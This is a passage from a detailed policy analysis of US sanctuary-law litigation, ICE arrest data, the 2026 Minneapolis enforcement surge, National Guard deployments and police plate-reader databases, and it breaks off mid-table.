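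Jenkins then rejected the broader claim that the policies were an obstacle to federal law. She wrote that cooperation under the immigration statutes is "permissive, not mandatory" (Reason's *Federal Court Rejects Trump Lawsuit Challenging Illinois Sanctuary Policies*). If declining to cooperate were an unlawful obstacle, states would have to help, and the anti-commandeering rule forbids Congress to require that. She dismissed the discrimination claim because only the federal government enforces civil immigration law, so the department could not name anyone in a comparable position whom Illinois treated better. Accepting that claim, she wrote, would be "an end-run around the Tenth Amendment" (Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Wins Dismissal of Trump Suit Over Sanctuary City Policy* (2025)). The Washington Times (2025) reported her suggestion that ICE should get a criminal warrant if it wanted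 to force a jail to cooperate.

Other judges followed her on most points. The table is based on ILRC's tracker, except for the entry on the New York City ruling, which is based on *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (Somin 2026).

| Defendant | Suit dismissed | Main reason | Federal appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Chicago and Cook County | July 2025 | Federal law makes cooperation voluntary | Seventh Circuit |
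| Colorado and Denver | March 2026 | Federal law makes cooperation voluntary | Tenth Circuit |
| Boston | May 2026 | Massachusetts law would still bar detainer holds | First Circuit |
| Newark and three other New Jersey cities | June 2026 | A statewide directive would still limit cooperation | Third Circuit |
| Minnesota, Minneapolis, St Paul and Hennepin County | July 2026 | The federal reading would breach the anti-commandeering rule | Eighth Circuit |
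| New Jersey, over the use of state property | September 2026 | A state may control its own buildings | None listed |
| New York City | October 2026 | Federal law does not displace the city's rules, and could not | Not known |

In Colorado, Judge Gordon Gallagher wrote that if the state had to honour detainers, it and Denver would bear the cost of enforcing a federal scheme and lose control of their own resources. He also thought that letting federal agents use Denver's jails without the city's consent would raise a problem under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Sanctuary Laws Survive Trump Administration Challenge* (2026)).

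The Minnesota ruling is harder to dismiss as partisan, because Trump appointed the judge, Eric Tostrud. The government argued that the law on 287(g) agreements overrode the state's limits. Tostrud answered that the law lets each state choose whether to sign one, according to Courthouse News' *Judge tosses feds' suit over Minnesota 'sanctuary city' policies*.

The rulings for Boston and the New Jersey cities are weaker precedents. Both judges held that the federal government lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because striking down the cities' rules would have changed little while the state rules remained. The Boston judge also found that the city's ordinance complied with section 1373. Neither ruling settles whether the state rules are lawful.

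Judge Reyes dealt most directly with the claim that the government only wanted to remove obstacles. He conceded that New York City would not have to enforce immigration law if he struck down its rules, and he called the city's argument on this point correct "at least partially". But the city could no longer stop its employees from spending working hours and public money on federal enforcement, which he thought amounted to a "backdoor around the Tenth Amendment". If the city cannot tell a police officer what to do on duty, the federal government gains the use of that officer without ordering the city to do anything. His answer is convincing for detention and staff time but less complete for information, because an officer who passes on a release date uses hardly any of the city's resources.

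In the New Jersey case, Governor Mikie Sherrill had barred immigration agents from the non-public parts of state property unless they had a judicial warrant. The judge treated the state like any other property owner deciding who may enter, and noted that agents could work from other places.

ILRC's tracker, whose latest entries date from September 2026, lists no Supreme Court review of any sanctuary law and no appeals court ruling on Illinois, Colorado, Minnesota or Boston. The trial judges agree largely because of *Murphy*, so their agreement would not survive if the Supreme Court narrowed that decision. The states may also do worse in newer suits over undercover number plates. According to the complaint against Oregon, for example, the state stopped issuing these plates to federal agencies but not to state and local police. If that is true, the federal government can point to a comparable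 group that the state treats better, which it could not do in Illinois.

### The federal victory in Virginia and its reversal

The government's best result came from Virginia, where an April 2026 law set conditions for 287(g) agreements. Local agencies could keep their agreements only if ICE agreed, among other things, not to make arrests at schools, churches or polling places. Existing agreements would become void unless agencies rewrote them by 1 September. The Justice Department called this "functionally banning" the agreements. *Judge Pauses Key Part of Virginia Law Limiting ICE Cooperation* (Chastain, 2026) cites a count of 28 Virginia agencies with ICE contracts.

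On 31 August, Judge Robert Payne barred Virginia from interfering with existing 287(g) agreements but left in place its ban on new ones by agencies that had never taken part (Schmidt 2026, *Federal Judge Effectively Blocks New State Law Limiting Virginia's Cooperation*). Payne found that the law regulated federal officers. The government had also invoked the Contracts Clause, which forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, and *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* (Somin 2026) attributed the rare federal win to that clause. A judge in New York had rejected the same argument four weeks earlier. She let the state end its local agencies' 287(g) agreements because it had a legitimate interest in how its police spent their time.

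The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and four neighbouring states, lifted this part of Payne's order on 23 November. All three judges agreed that Virginia could enforce its conditions while the case continued. The existing agreements allowed the local party to leave, so the state broke no promise by requiring that party to do so. "Just as the commonwealth was allowed to make one choice in the past," Judge Toby Heytens wrote, it could make a different one in the future (All Virginia News' *Federal appeals court lets Virginia limit local ICE cooperation* (2026)).

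The same judges voted two to one to keep Virginia's mask law blocked for federal agents. Heytens reasoned that states may not give orders to the federal government, just as Congress may not give orders to the states. Courts in New York, Philadelphia and California have also stopped mask or identification rules from applying to federal officers. A state can therefore forbid its own deputies to wear masks but cannot prosecute an ICE agent for wearing one.

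Within days, the ruling led the sheriff's office in Loudoun County, outside Washington, to suspend its 287(g) agreement, under which it had transferred 330 prisoners to ICE that year. The office would now release prisoners on their scheduled date instead of holding them for up to 48 hours until agents arrived, according to *Virginia sheriff's ICE partnership halted by court ruling after 330 inmate transfers*.

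Heytens's reasoning also suggests that ICE could protect future agreements by removing the local party's right to leave. In a claim filed in August 2026, New Mexico alleges that ICE and Otero County rewrote a detention contract so that only ICE could end it, while legislators were debating a ban. The case is still open. If the contract survives, a county could bind itself to ICE in a way that its state could not easily undo.

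### Paying for help and requiring it

The anti-commandeering rule applies only to federal orders, so the administration has had more success paying agencies to sign 287(g) agreements and relying on friendly states to require them. According to Stateline, the agreements now exist in 39 states but are concentrated in Texas and Florida. Some agreements cover only prisoners in the local jail, while the "task force" form lets officers question and arrest people over immigration status during ordinary patrols. ICE dropped this form in 2012 and revived it in 2025. In a brief supporting Virginia, Legal Aid Justice Center (2026) called the growth of task force agreements in the state unprecedented and argued that new federal payments undercut the state's control over its own police.

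No court has found the payments coercive, but a town that budgets around them will find it hard to leave the agreement.

Florida, Texas, Louisiana and Georgia have gone further and required local agencies to assign staff to ICE, according to Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein. Texas has also required its jails to comply with detainers since 2017. States can impose these requirements because counties and cities are part of the state, as Illinois sheriffs learned when they opposed the registration of rifles. The states hold the power to refuse to work with ICE, and a city can refuse only if its state allows it. A sheriff in Austin who does not want to work with ICE has as little constitutional protection from the state legislature as a sheriff in Loudoun County, Virginia, who does.

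New Jersey's experience shows that banning formal agreements achieves little if jails cooperate informally. The state ended its 287(g) agreements in 2019, but some sheriffs kept letting ICE agents into their jails. In 2017, the Morris County sheriff had said he saw no need for an agreement because ICE already came to his jail every other day.

### Arrests in Texas, Illinois and Massachusetts

The Deportation Data Project, a research group, obtained ICE's records of where it made arrests through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein of the Prison Policy Initiative, a group that campaigns against mass imprisonment, used these to count the arrests in each state from 20 January to 15 October 2025. The rates below are their counts divided by census population estimates for 2024.

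| ICE arrests per 100,000 residents | In jails and other lock-ups | Elsewhere | Total | Share in jails and lock-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 110 | 63 | 173 | 64% |
| Florida | 65 | 35 | 100 | 65% |
| New Jersey | 34 | 29 | 63 | 54% |
| Illinois | 6 | 24 | 30 | 19% |
| Massachusetts | 5 | 67 | 72 | 7% |
| United States | 33 | 31 | 64 | 52% |

The published rates for individual periods are less reliable. Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein counted the 148 days after 20 May as 128, so their rates for that later period are about 16 percent too high. With the correct number of days, the Illinois rate rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, rather than almost tripling as they report. The mistake affects every state's rate by the same proportion, so it does not change how the states rank.

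Texas had almost six times as many ICE arrests per resident as Illinois. The rate was about twenty times as high in jails and lock-ups, but only about two and a half times as high elsewhere. One would expect this pattern if the Illinois rules worked, since they keep ICE out of jails but do not stop it from making arrests elsewhere.

Total ICE arrests in Massachusetts were above the national average, even with the state's jails closed to ICE. The agency made 382 arrests in jails and lock-ups and 4,747 elsewhere, and its arrest rate outside jails was higher than in Texas. This pattern was already visible before 20 May, when the White House pressed ICE to raise its arrests sharply. The state's highest court had ruled in 2017 that local officers had no power to hold people on detainers, so ICE's Boston office had had eight years to adapt to working without the jails. That may explain part of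 the difference, though these figures cannot prove it.

Closing the jails to ICE still made a difference in Massachusetts. Street arrests take more agents and time than jail transfers, and they often reach different people. The Massachusetts rules probably kept many people with arrest records out of ICE custody, while agents who could not work in the jails arrested others at home, at work or in court. A resident with no criminal record might have been safer if the jails had cooperated and the agents had stayed there, though agents with access to jails do not necessarily limit their arrests to them.

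Tom Homan, the president's border adviser, had implied that sanctuary jurisdictions would see more street arrests. He promised to "flood the zone" in sanctuary cities and said there was no such problem in Florida, where every sheriff worked with ICE. But in Stateline's analysis of arrests up to 10 March 2026, seven of the ten states with the highest rates of street arrests relative to their noncitizen populations had cooperative policies. The other three places in the top ten were Maine, Minnesota and the District of Columbia, which all restrict transfers from jails. West Virginia, a cooperative state, had the highest rate because agents arrested hundreds of people there in a single operation and the state has only about 17,100 noncitizens. Florida ranked fortieth, as Homan's claim would suggest, but its rate was about the same as that of Washington State, which limits cooperation.

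Stateline's results for jails were much more consistent. Oregon, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Washington State, which all strictly limit cooperation, had the lowest rates of jail arrests. The five states with the highest rates were Wyoming, West Virginia, Mississippi, Alabama and New Mexico. States with high rates generally restrict or ban sanctuary policies, but New Mexico had some limits on cooperation. In July 2026 its ethics commission sued the state corrections department for allegedly ignoring those limits.

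### What else could explain the differences

Noncitizens make up a larger share of the population in Texas than in Illinois, so ICE would make more arrests there whatever the law said. But the share is less than twice as large, which is too small a difference to explain the gap. Halving the Texas rates to allow for it leaves about 55 jail arrests per 100,000 residents, against 6 in Illinois, and about 32 arrests elsewhere, against 24. Most of the remaining difference is in jail arrests. Stateline divided arrests by the number of noncitizens and still found the lowest jail rates in the strictest states.

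Deliberate targeting is harder to adjust for. The administration sent agents to places whose politicians it wanted to punish, including Minneapolis, which raised street arrests in sanctuary states for reasons unrelated to what their jails did. This may make sanctuary laws look less effective at reducing total arrests than they are. States with strict laws also differ from Texas in their distance from the border, the number of detention beds nearby and how often their police arrest people for minor offences. Hausman's earlier before-and-after study could separate these influences from the effect of the law better than a comparison between states can.

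About 15 percent of the records named no state. Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein worked out the location for most of these from other details, but they could not separate arrests in Washington, DC, from those in Virginia. In September 2025 ICE flew 131 people from Chicago to El Paso before processing them, so it may have recorded some Illinois arrests as Texas arrests. Adding all 131 to the Illinois total would raise it by less than 4 percent. More seriously, the state counts leave out arrests by the Border Patrol, whose agents took part in several of the big city operations.

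The state-by-state arrest figures also end in March 2026. ICE made a record 51,000 arrests in July 2026 but has not published their locations, so nobody outside the agency can yet check whether the pattern has held.

### More transfers from jails, and fewer people with convictions

Sanctuary laws kept jail arrests low but did not stop them from rising. By October 2025 the Justice Department had sued over limits on cooperation in California, Colorado, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York, in some cases suing only a city. Daily arrests in jails and lock-ups were higher after 20 May than before in all seven states. They rose from 1.7 to 3.4 in Illinois, from 2.1 to 4.0 in New York and from 13 to 23 in California, but by only 2 percent in Colorado and Minnesota. They fell in Maryland and Rhode Island, two other states at odds with the administration over cooperation.

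The increase seems to be due mainly to a change in whom ICE chose to collect. Blair and Hausman (2026), in *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration*, write that under President Biden the agency often declined to collect prisoners who did not meet its priorities, such as those without a serious conviction. The second Trump administration dropped those priorities. ICE then sought many more people from jails that had always been willing to hand them over, or that had to under an exception in state law. The arrest category also includes some state and federal prisons, which local sanctuary rules may not cover. ICE stopped listing these separately in July 2025, so the records do not show how much of the increase came from county jails.

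Blair and Hausman found that transfers from jails and prisons roughly doubled nationwide between the second half of 2024 and January 2026, while street arrests rose elevenfold. Deportations that began with an ICE arrest inside the country rose fivefold. Both authors have worked for or advised immigrants' rights organisations, but they have published their data and code. Their figures show that ICE can now make very large numbers of arrests without local jails, something it had rarely tried before 2025. It needed agents from other federal agencies and a great deal of new money to do so.

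Most of the extra arrests were of people with no convictions. Arrests of people in this group rose more than eightfold, while arrests of people with violent convictions rose by 37 percent. East, Patler and Cox (2026), in *ICE Arrests across Trump's First and Second Terms*, found the same tendency in arrests from September 2015 to October 2025. The share of people with convictions fell at the start of both Trump presidencies, and much more sharply in 2025. Street arrests explain only part of the fall, because the share also dropped within each method of arrest. The share also varied widely between ICE's regional areas. Local jails' refusal to hand over prisoners therefore cannot be the only reason ICE arrests so many people without convictions, because the share with convictions also fell among the prisoners whom jails did hand over.

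A jail's decision to hand someone over to ICE now matters more, because detainees with no conviction and no earlier deportation order are much less likely to be released while a judge considers their case. In late 2024, ICE or an immigration judge released 35 percent of this group within 60 days, often on bond. By early 2026, that figure had fallen to 7 percent, and the government deported more than half of the group within 60 days.

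## Federal deployments in Minneapolis, Chicago and Washington, 2025 and 2026

ICE's street arrests rose sharply after 2025 partly because President Trump sent large federal forces into cities whose leaders opposed him. He used immigration agents in Minneapolis, tried to add soldiers in Chicago, and in Washington also took command of the city's police.

### Operation Metro Surge

About 80 ICE officers worked in Minneapolis and St Paul before DHS launched Operation Metro Surge at the start of December 2025, according to JURIST's *US federal court denies Minnesota bid to stop ‘Operation Metro Surge’*. By January the cities had roughly 3,000 federal agents, many of them from the Border Patrol, five times the Minneapolis police force of about 600 officers. The administration said the agents were there to arrest criminals and investigate fraud in the state's social programmes, and that local sanctuary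 policies had made so many necessary.

On 7 January 2026 an ICE agent, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good, a US citizen, as she tried to drive away from him. DHS said he had fired in self-defence. On 24 January two federal officers killed Alex Pretti, a nurse at a veterans' hospital who had gone to help someone whom agents had pushed to the ground. They fired more than ten shots in about five seconds, according to Mitchell Hamline School of Law's *Overview of ongoing cases and investigations of individual DHS agent misconduct*. DHS at first described Pretti, who was legally carrying a pistol, as an attacker, but bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone.

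A city ordinance bars the Minneapolis police from enforcing immigration law, so they took no part in the arrests. But they still had to respond to the emergency calls, abandoned cars and angry crowds that the raids caused. After Pretti's death the police chief, Brian O'Hara, refused a federal request that his officers leave the scene. Federal agents still kept state investigators out, even though the investigators had a judge's warrant. Governor Tim Walz sent Minnesota's own National Guard to support the city police.

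The operation therefore used a good deal of local police time without local consent. Federal judge Katherine Menendez listed police overtime, slower responses to emergency calls, falling school attendance and "extreme hardship for small businesses" among its effects, in a passage reproduced in *AG Ellison* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The federal government did not dispute these effects. A lawyer for the state told her that school attendance had fallen by half in some areas and that frightened patients were going without medical care. The city's preliminary estimate of the damage in January alone was about $203 million, mostly from lost business and wages and the need for emergency help with food and rent.

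### Why the judge let it continue

Minnesota and the two cities sued on 12 January. They argued that the surge had in effect commandeered their staff by forcing them to deal with its consequences, and that its real purpose was to make the state and cities give up their sanctuary policies. Their best evidence of that purpose was a letter that Attorney General Pam Bondi sent to Walz on the day Pretti died. In it, she asked the state to hand over welfare records, repeal its sanctuary policies and give the Justice Department access to its voter rolls.

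At the 26 January hearing in *Minnesota v. Noem*, Menendez kept asking where the legal line was, according to Parloff's (2026) live account. She asked whether 50 agents with orders to cause chaos would violate the Tenth Amendment, and whether 3,000 agents who broke no laws would. Brian Carter, for the state, conceded that his first argument would be much harder to make against 3,000 officers "behaving like boy scouts". Menendez then imagined a state that legalised all drugs and a federal government that sent extra agents to make up for the missing local enforcement. Carter agreed that this would be lawful, but said Minnesota's case was different because the federal government wanted to change the state's policy.

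The government's lawyer, Brantley Mayers, replied that the surge was this kind of compensation, because cities that would not open their jails needed more federal officers on the street. Menendez doubted this, since much of what the agents were doing had nothing to do with access to jails. She also asked Carter what an order would say, and whether it should limit how many agents the government could keep in Minnesota or decide whether they could wear masks. He suggested a return to the number of agents there before the surge.

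On 31 January the judge refused the injunction. The Supreme Court's commandeering cases concern laws that tell states what to do, and nobody had ordered Minnesota's officers to do anything. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2026) quoted her as writing that the state had offered "no metric by which to determine when lawful law enforcement becomes unlawful commandeering". She thought the costs to local budgets were a weak basis for a claim, because the Supreme Court had held in *United States v. Texas* (2023) that such indirect costs do not by themselves entitle a state to sue. Associated Press' *Judge says she won't halt the immigration enforcement surge* (2026) reports that she found evidence for both sides on motive. The state also argued that the Constitution entitles states to equal treatment, but the cases it relied on were about statutes, and she thought a president needed to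 be free to decide where to send officers. An appeals court had also just suspended a much narrower order of hers protecting protesters.

Legal scholars disagreed about the ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal District Court Judge Rejects Minnesota's Anti-Commandeering Arguments* (2026) defends it, arguing that federal law often burdens states and that letting a state sue over the burden would give it a veto over enforcement. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responds that lawful federal actions become coercion when the government carries them out for that purpose and on a large enough scale. It adds that raids that close schools directly stop a state from doing its own work. The Cato argument describes the events in Minneapolis better, but it gives judges no way to decide how many agents amount to coercion.

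Judges have found it easier to identify coercion when the government uses a legal document. On 20 January the Justice Department served grand jury subpoenas on six Minnesota offices, including those of Walz and the Minneapolis mayor, Jacob Frey, demanding records about immigration enforcement. In June Judge Patrick Schiltz cancelled all six. He had "no doubt" that the department had issued them to coerce the officials or punish them for refusing to help, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Court Strikes Down Subpoenas of Minnesota Officials on Anti-Commandeering Grounds* (2026). Schiltz had an existing legal test to apply, because a court may cancel a subpoena whose main purpose is improper. He also found that the department could not offer a plausible reason for its investigation, whereas even Minnesota accepted that federal agents may enforce immigration law.

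### How the operation ended

Tom Homan took over in Minneapolis days after Pretti's death, replacing the Border Patrol commander who had been the operation's public face. On 4 February he withdrew 700 agents, and on 12 February he announced that the operation was over. The main reasons he gave, according to CBS News' *Border czar says Minnesota ICE surge is ending* (2026), were that agents had arrested many people he considered threats to public safety and that they now needed emergency back-up against protesters much less often.

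Homan also credited local authorities with better cooperation. Washington Examiner's *Homan* reported that ICE could now work with county jails in ways the state had not previously allowed. According to Minnesota Reformer's *Border czar Tom Homan announces end to Operation Metro Surge* (2026), the sheriffs had agreed to tell ICE when they were about to release someone it wanted. But the sheriffs said they had been doing this for years. Homan said he was not asking them to hold anyone past the release date, which the state's attorney general had already advised would be illegal.

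The administration gained little from these terms that it had not had in November. Minneapolis and St Paul kept their ordinances, which were still in force in July when a court dismissed the federal suit against them. Some jails may have begun to cooperate more, but Bondi did not get the change in policy she had asked for.

Politics better explains the timing of the withdrawal. Axios' *ICE surge in Minnesota is over, border czar Homan says* (2026) called the ten-week operation "politically toxic" for the White House. In a New York Times and Siena poll taken after Good's death, 61 percent of voters said ICE's tactics had gone too far. After Pretti's death, Senate Democrats refused to pass the DHS budget without new limits on its agents, and the department's regular funding lapsed two days after Homan announced the withdrawal. His announcement came less than three weeks after Pretti was killed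 and less than two weeks after a judge had allowed the agents to stay.

Minnesota is still pursuing its lawsuit. At a hearing in September, the Justice Department argued that the case no longer served a purpose because the agents had left. The state quoted what Homan said the day after he ended the operation, "If we need to come back, we'll come back" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defends Metro Surge lawsuit from DOJ’s motion to dismiss*, 2026).

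### Soldiers in Chicago

When federal agents faced similar protests in Los Angeles and Chicago in 2025, the president called up the National Guard. A governor normally commands a state's Guard. The president can take command of it, as Eisenhower did in Arkansas, but only if a law allows him to federalize it.

Federalized guardsmen are also subject to the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which forbids using the military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Southern Democrats had pushed for the Act to stop federal troops from policing elections in their states. The Act generally bars soldiers from making arrests, searching people and controlling crowds, though they may supply equipment and transport. It does not apply to guardsmen under a governor's command, so Walz could use the Minnesota Guard to help the Minneapolis police.

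In June 2025 Trump federalized about 4,000 California guardsmen over the governor's objection and sent them to Los Angeles with 700 marines. According to the ruling by Breyer (2025), a federal judge in San Francisco, some protesters there had thrown concrete at federal officers and tried to break through a garage gate with rolling dumpsters. Breyer held that the soldiers had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by blocking traffic and controlling crowds, but an appeals court suspended his order. In October Trump federalized 300 Illinois guardsmen and brought in about 200 more from Texas to protect immigration agents and buildings around Chicago.

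President Trump relied on a federal law, 10 U.S.C. 12406, which lets a president federalize the National Guard if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Both sides in the litigation at first took "regular forces" to mean civilian officers such as ICE agents, and argued about how bad the protests were. Judge April Perry, in Chicago, read the history of the 1908 law that the phrase comes from and concluded that it meant the full-time army. At that time the army had a better reputation for discipline than the state militias, so Congress expected a president to use it first.

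The Supreme Court agreed with her by six votes to three on 23 December 2025. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* sets out the reasoning of the five justices who signed the main opinion. They reasoned that if the section requires a president first to be unable to enforce the law with the army, it probably applies only where the army could legally do so. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the army to enforce the law, and Trump had cited no statute that made an exception. The government replied that guarding federal staff and buildings is not executing the laws, so the Act did not apply. The justices answered that, if so, the section could not justify the deployment either, because it too concerns executing the laws.

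Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the president had not yet determined that the army would be inadequate. Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented. The order was preliminary, but Trump soon announced that he would withdraw the federalized troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. He promised to return, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form".

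The Insurrection Act is his clearest remaining option. It has three main provisions and counts as an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act.

| Law | When the president may use it | Whom he may send | Must the state ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 12406 | Invasion, rebellion, or inability to execute federal law with the regular forces | The Guard | No |
| Insurrection Act, first provision | An insurrection against a state's government | The Guard or the army | Yes |
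| Insurrection Act, second provision | Obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts | The Guard or the army | No |
| Insurrection Act, third provision | Violence or conspiracy obstructs federal law, or deprives people of rights that the state fails to protect | The Guard or the army | No |

The second and third provisions are broad, and Eisenhower relied on them at Little Rock. The administration maintains that no court may review a president's decision to use the Act. The Supreme Court has not settled how far judges can review that decision, but its willingness to interpret section 12406 suggests that it would at least interpret the Act's terms. The administration weakened its own case when it explained to the Court why it needed the Guard in Chicago. It said that using regular soldiers would "significantly impede execution of the federal immigration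 laws", because they train to fight enemies and would provoke more resistance.

Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act in Minneapolis in January 2026 but ended the immigration operation there without doing so. Soldiers could have done only some of the work that local police were withholding. They can guard a building or hold back a crowd, but they do not know which people ICE is looking for or where those people live.

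### The takeover of Washington's police

In Washington the president could command the local police instead of replacing them. The Constitution gives Congress full power over the capital. In the Home Rule Act of 1973, Congress let residents elect a mayor and council, but section 740 of the act requires the mayor to provide the services of the city's police for federal purposes if the president finds an emergency. The arrangement ends after 30 days unless Congress extends it.

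On 11 August 2025, Trump became the first president to use section 740 of the District of Columbia Home Rule Act. He cited violent crime, which had fallen to a thirty-year low the year before. Three days later, Attorney General Pam Bondi tried to make the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration Washington's "emergency police commissioner" and to cancel police rules that limited help to ICE. The city sued the next day. A judge indicated that the law let the president ask the mayor for police services but did not let him install his own chief. The administration then rewrote the order, leaving police chief Pamela Smith in charge of the force.

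The administration still got much of what it wanted on immigration. Before the lawsuit, Smith had told her officers that they could give immigration agents information about people they stopped in traffic and help transport the agents' detainees. By signing an order, the president gained a claim on the services of Washington's police, about 3,200 officers who already knew the city. DHS later gathered roughly as many agents in Minnesota from all over the country. The 30 days ran out on 10 September, and Congress did not extend them. By then the mayor, Muriel Bowser, had ordered the city to keep coordinating with federal forces, though her order did not commit the city to helping ICE.

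No state has a law like section 740, and Congress could not pass one for the states without conflicting with the anti-commandeering rule. The section 740 power in Washington is narrower than Papen's in Prussia because it is temporary and leaves the mayor in office.

The National Guard stayed in Washington after the police takeover ended. The capital has no governor, so the president always commands its Guard. Republican governors sent him more than a thousand extra soldiers. That November, in *DC v. Trump* (2025), Judge Jia Cobb found that the defence department had probably exceeded its powers by using the city's Guard to deter crime without the city's request. An appeals court let the soldiers stay while the case continued. On 26 November a gunman shot two West Virginia Guard members on patrol near the White House, and one of them, Sarah Beckstrom, died.

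### Prosecuting federal officers

A state that cannot make federal agents leave can still prosecute them for crimes. A president cannot pardon anyone for a state conviction, so the threat remains even when the administration supports the agent. But federal officers have a strong defence, because they are immune from state prosecution if federal law authorised the act and they did no more than was necessary and proper. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1890 in *In re Neagle*, when it freed a US marshal whom California had charged with murder for shooting a man who attacked a Supreme Court justice. An officer can also ask to move the case to a federal court, where county prosecutors still try it under state law but a federal judge decides on immunity, according to the Miami Herald.

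The prosecutor for Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, has charged two ICE agents over their conduct during the surge. The first, Gregory Morgan, is accused of pointing a gun at two people in another car in February while driving an unmarked rental car on the shoulder of a highway. In June Morgan asked to move the case to federal court (Thompson, 2026, *ICE agent charged in Hennepin County wants case moved to federal court*), and county prosecutors opposed the move. His immunity defence looks weak because he was returning to base at the end of his shift, which will make it hard to show that his duties required him to draw a gun.

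The second case concerns a shooting on 14 January. Christian Castro said that two men had attacked him with a shovel and a broom, and federal prosecutors charged the men with assault. City video contradicted his account, and the prosecutors dropped the charges. The county alleges that Castro was standing alone in a front yard when he fired through a closed door, hitting Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis in the leg.

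Police arrested Castro in Texas in May, and Minnesota asked Governor Greg Abbott to send him back, but Abbott neither agreed nor refused. Texas law lets the state hold someone for another state for only 90 days. As that limit approached, Minnesota asked a federal judge to act. He ruled that he had no jurisdiction until Abbott decided, and the law sets no deadline for that decision. Castro left jail on 27 August (Gonzalez and Gonzalez (2026), in *ICE officer charged in Minneapolis shooting released in Texas*). Courts have been able to order a governor to surrender an accused person since the Supreme Court overruled *Kentucky v. Dennison* in 1987, but a governor can still avoid doing so by delaying the decision.

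Federal prosecutors brought their own charges against Castro a week later, six counts of lying to the FBI. He pleaded not guilty (Hunter, 2026, *ICE agent pleads not guilty to making false statements about Minneapolis shooting*). A federal prosecutor in Minnesota had wanted to charge him with violating Sosa-Celis's rights, which carries a heavier penalty, but his superiors overruled him. Castro has since also appeared in the Minnesota court.

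Prosecutors have moved more slowly on the killings of Good and Pretti than on Morgan's case, because the federal government held the evidence in the killings, while the state police investigated Morgan's case without federal interference. The federal government did not hand over key items, including Good's car, until July (WPLG, *Feds turn over evidence in Renee Good and Alex Pretti killings*, 2026). In September the county had still not decided whether to charge anyone, and the decision had become an issue in the election for its next prosecutor (Sledge, *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms Over Minneapolis*, 2026).

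Sometimes a state does not know whom to charge. In January armed agents without a warrant broke down the door of ChongLy Scott Thao, a US citizen in St Paul, and took him out into the snow in his underwear. They drove him around until they worked out that he was a citizen, then took him home. The agents wore masks and had changed the number plates on their vehicles, so the county sheriff could not trace them. In July the county sued DHS to obtain the evidence.

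Mask and badge laws might prevent this, but courts have blocked them for federal agents on two grounds. A state may not treat federal officers worse than its own, and it may not directly regulate how they do their work. California's mask ban failed on the first ground in February 2026 because it covered federal agents but exempted the state police. Legislators can fix that flaw by covering all officers, but the Virginia ruling rested on the second ground, which better drafting would not overcome. A general criminal law, such as a law against assault, is safer because it applies to everyone and was not written to control federal operations.

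### What it cost to do without the local police

By early February the White House had counted at least 4,000 arrests in Minnesota. If an average of 2,000 agents worked five days a week for nine weeks, each arrest took more than 20 agent-days, whereas collecting a prisoner from a cooperative jail might take a fifth of a day. The comparison is rough because some agents were investigating fraud or protecting colleagues from crowds. But a force that needs thousands of agents for one metropolitan area cannot run similar operations in many others at once.

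The financial cost is harder to establish. At an assumed $600 a day for pay, lodging and meals, 2,000 agents would have cost nearly $19,000 per arrest, or about $75 million in total over the same nine weeks. The city estimated that Minneapolis lost more than twice that total in January alone, so residents probably bore more of the cost than the Treasury. Soldiers were more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Guard and marine deployments to American cities in 2025 had cost $496 million by the end of December.

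The surge also strained the federal government's legal staff. At least six federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned in January over the Justice Department's handling of Good's death. Those who stayed had to answer hundreds of petitions from detainees while their office prosecuted protesters. By June, 18 of the office's 36 protest cases had failed, according to Mitchell Hamline School of Law. That month the office charged 15 more people with conspiracy and other crimes, partly for following agents and keeping a database of the agents' vehicles.

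The administration kept pursuing mass arrests despite these consequences. ICE's record month for arrests was July 2026, five months after Homan ended the surge.

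## Plate readers and shared police databases

Minneapolis police would not help federal agents find the people they were looking for, so the agents had to search for them themselves. But police forces keep much of what they know in databases, and a federal agent who can search those databases may not need the officers' help. ICE already learns automatically who local police have fingerprinted. Cameras that read licence plates cover more people, because they record everyone who drives past, including those who have never had contact with the police.

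### From a camera in Renton to the Border Patrol

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, dominates the market for these cameras. It started in 2017 and had more than 120,000 of them by August 2026, according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, wants cities to cancel their contracts with Flock.

Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) obtained Flock's search logs from police in Washington State for *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). State law bars the police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. The logs make it possible to follow the record of a car that passes a police camera in Renton, near Seattle. The camera photographs the car, software reads the plate, and Flock stores the result in a central database. Users can search by plate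 number, make, colour or a detail such as a roof rack, and can reportedly list vehicles that often travel near one another.

Renton's police can keep their plate reader records to themselves, share them with chosen agencies, or open them to other police forces in the state or the whole country. According to The Independent, Flock told Congress in August 2025 that 75 percent of its customers had joined its national lookup, which lets every member search every other member's data. A department that wants to search other cities' data therefore has a strong reason to share its own.

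On 23 May 2025 someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office searched 89 networks, including Renton's, twice for records from roughly the previous day and gave the reason as "ICE". On 23 June the Border Patrol itself searched Renton's records twice. Neither agency needed a Renton officer to do anything, and Renton had not explicitly agreed to share with the Border Patrol.

Several people could have kept the car's record from federal agents, but each refusal leaves another route open.

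| Who can refuse | How | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
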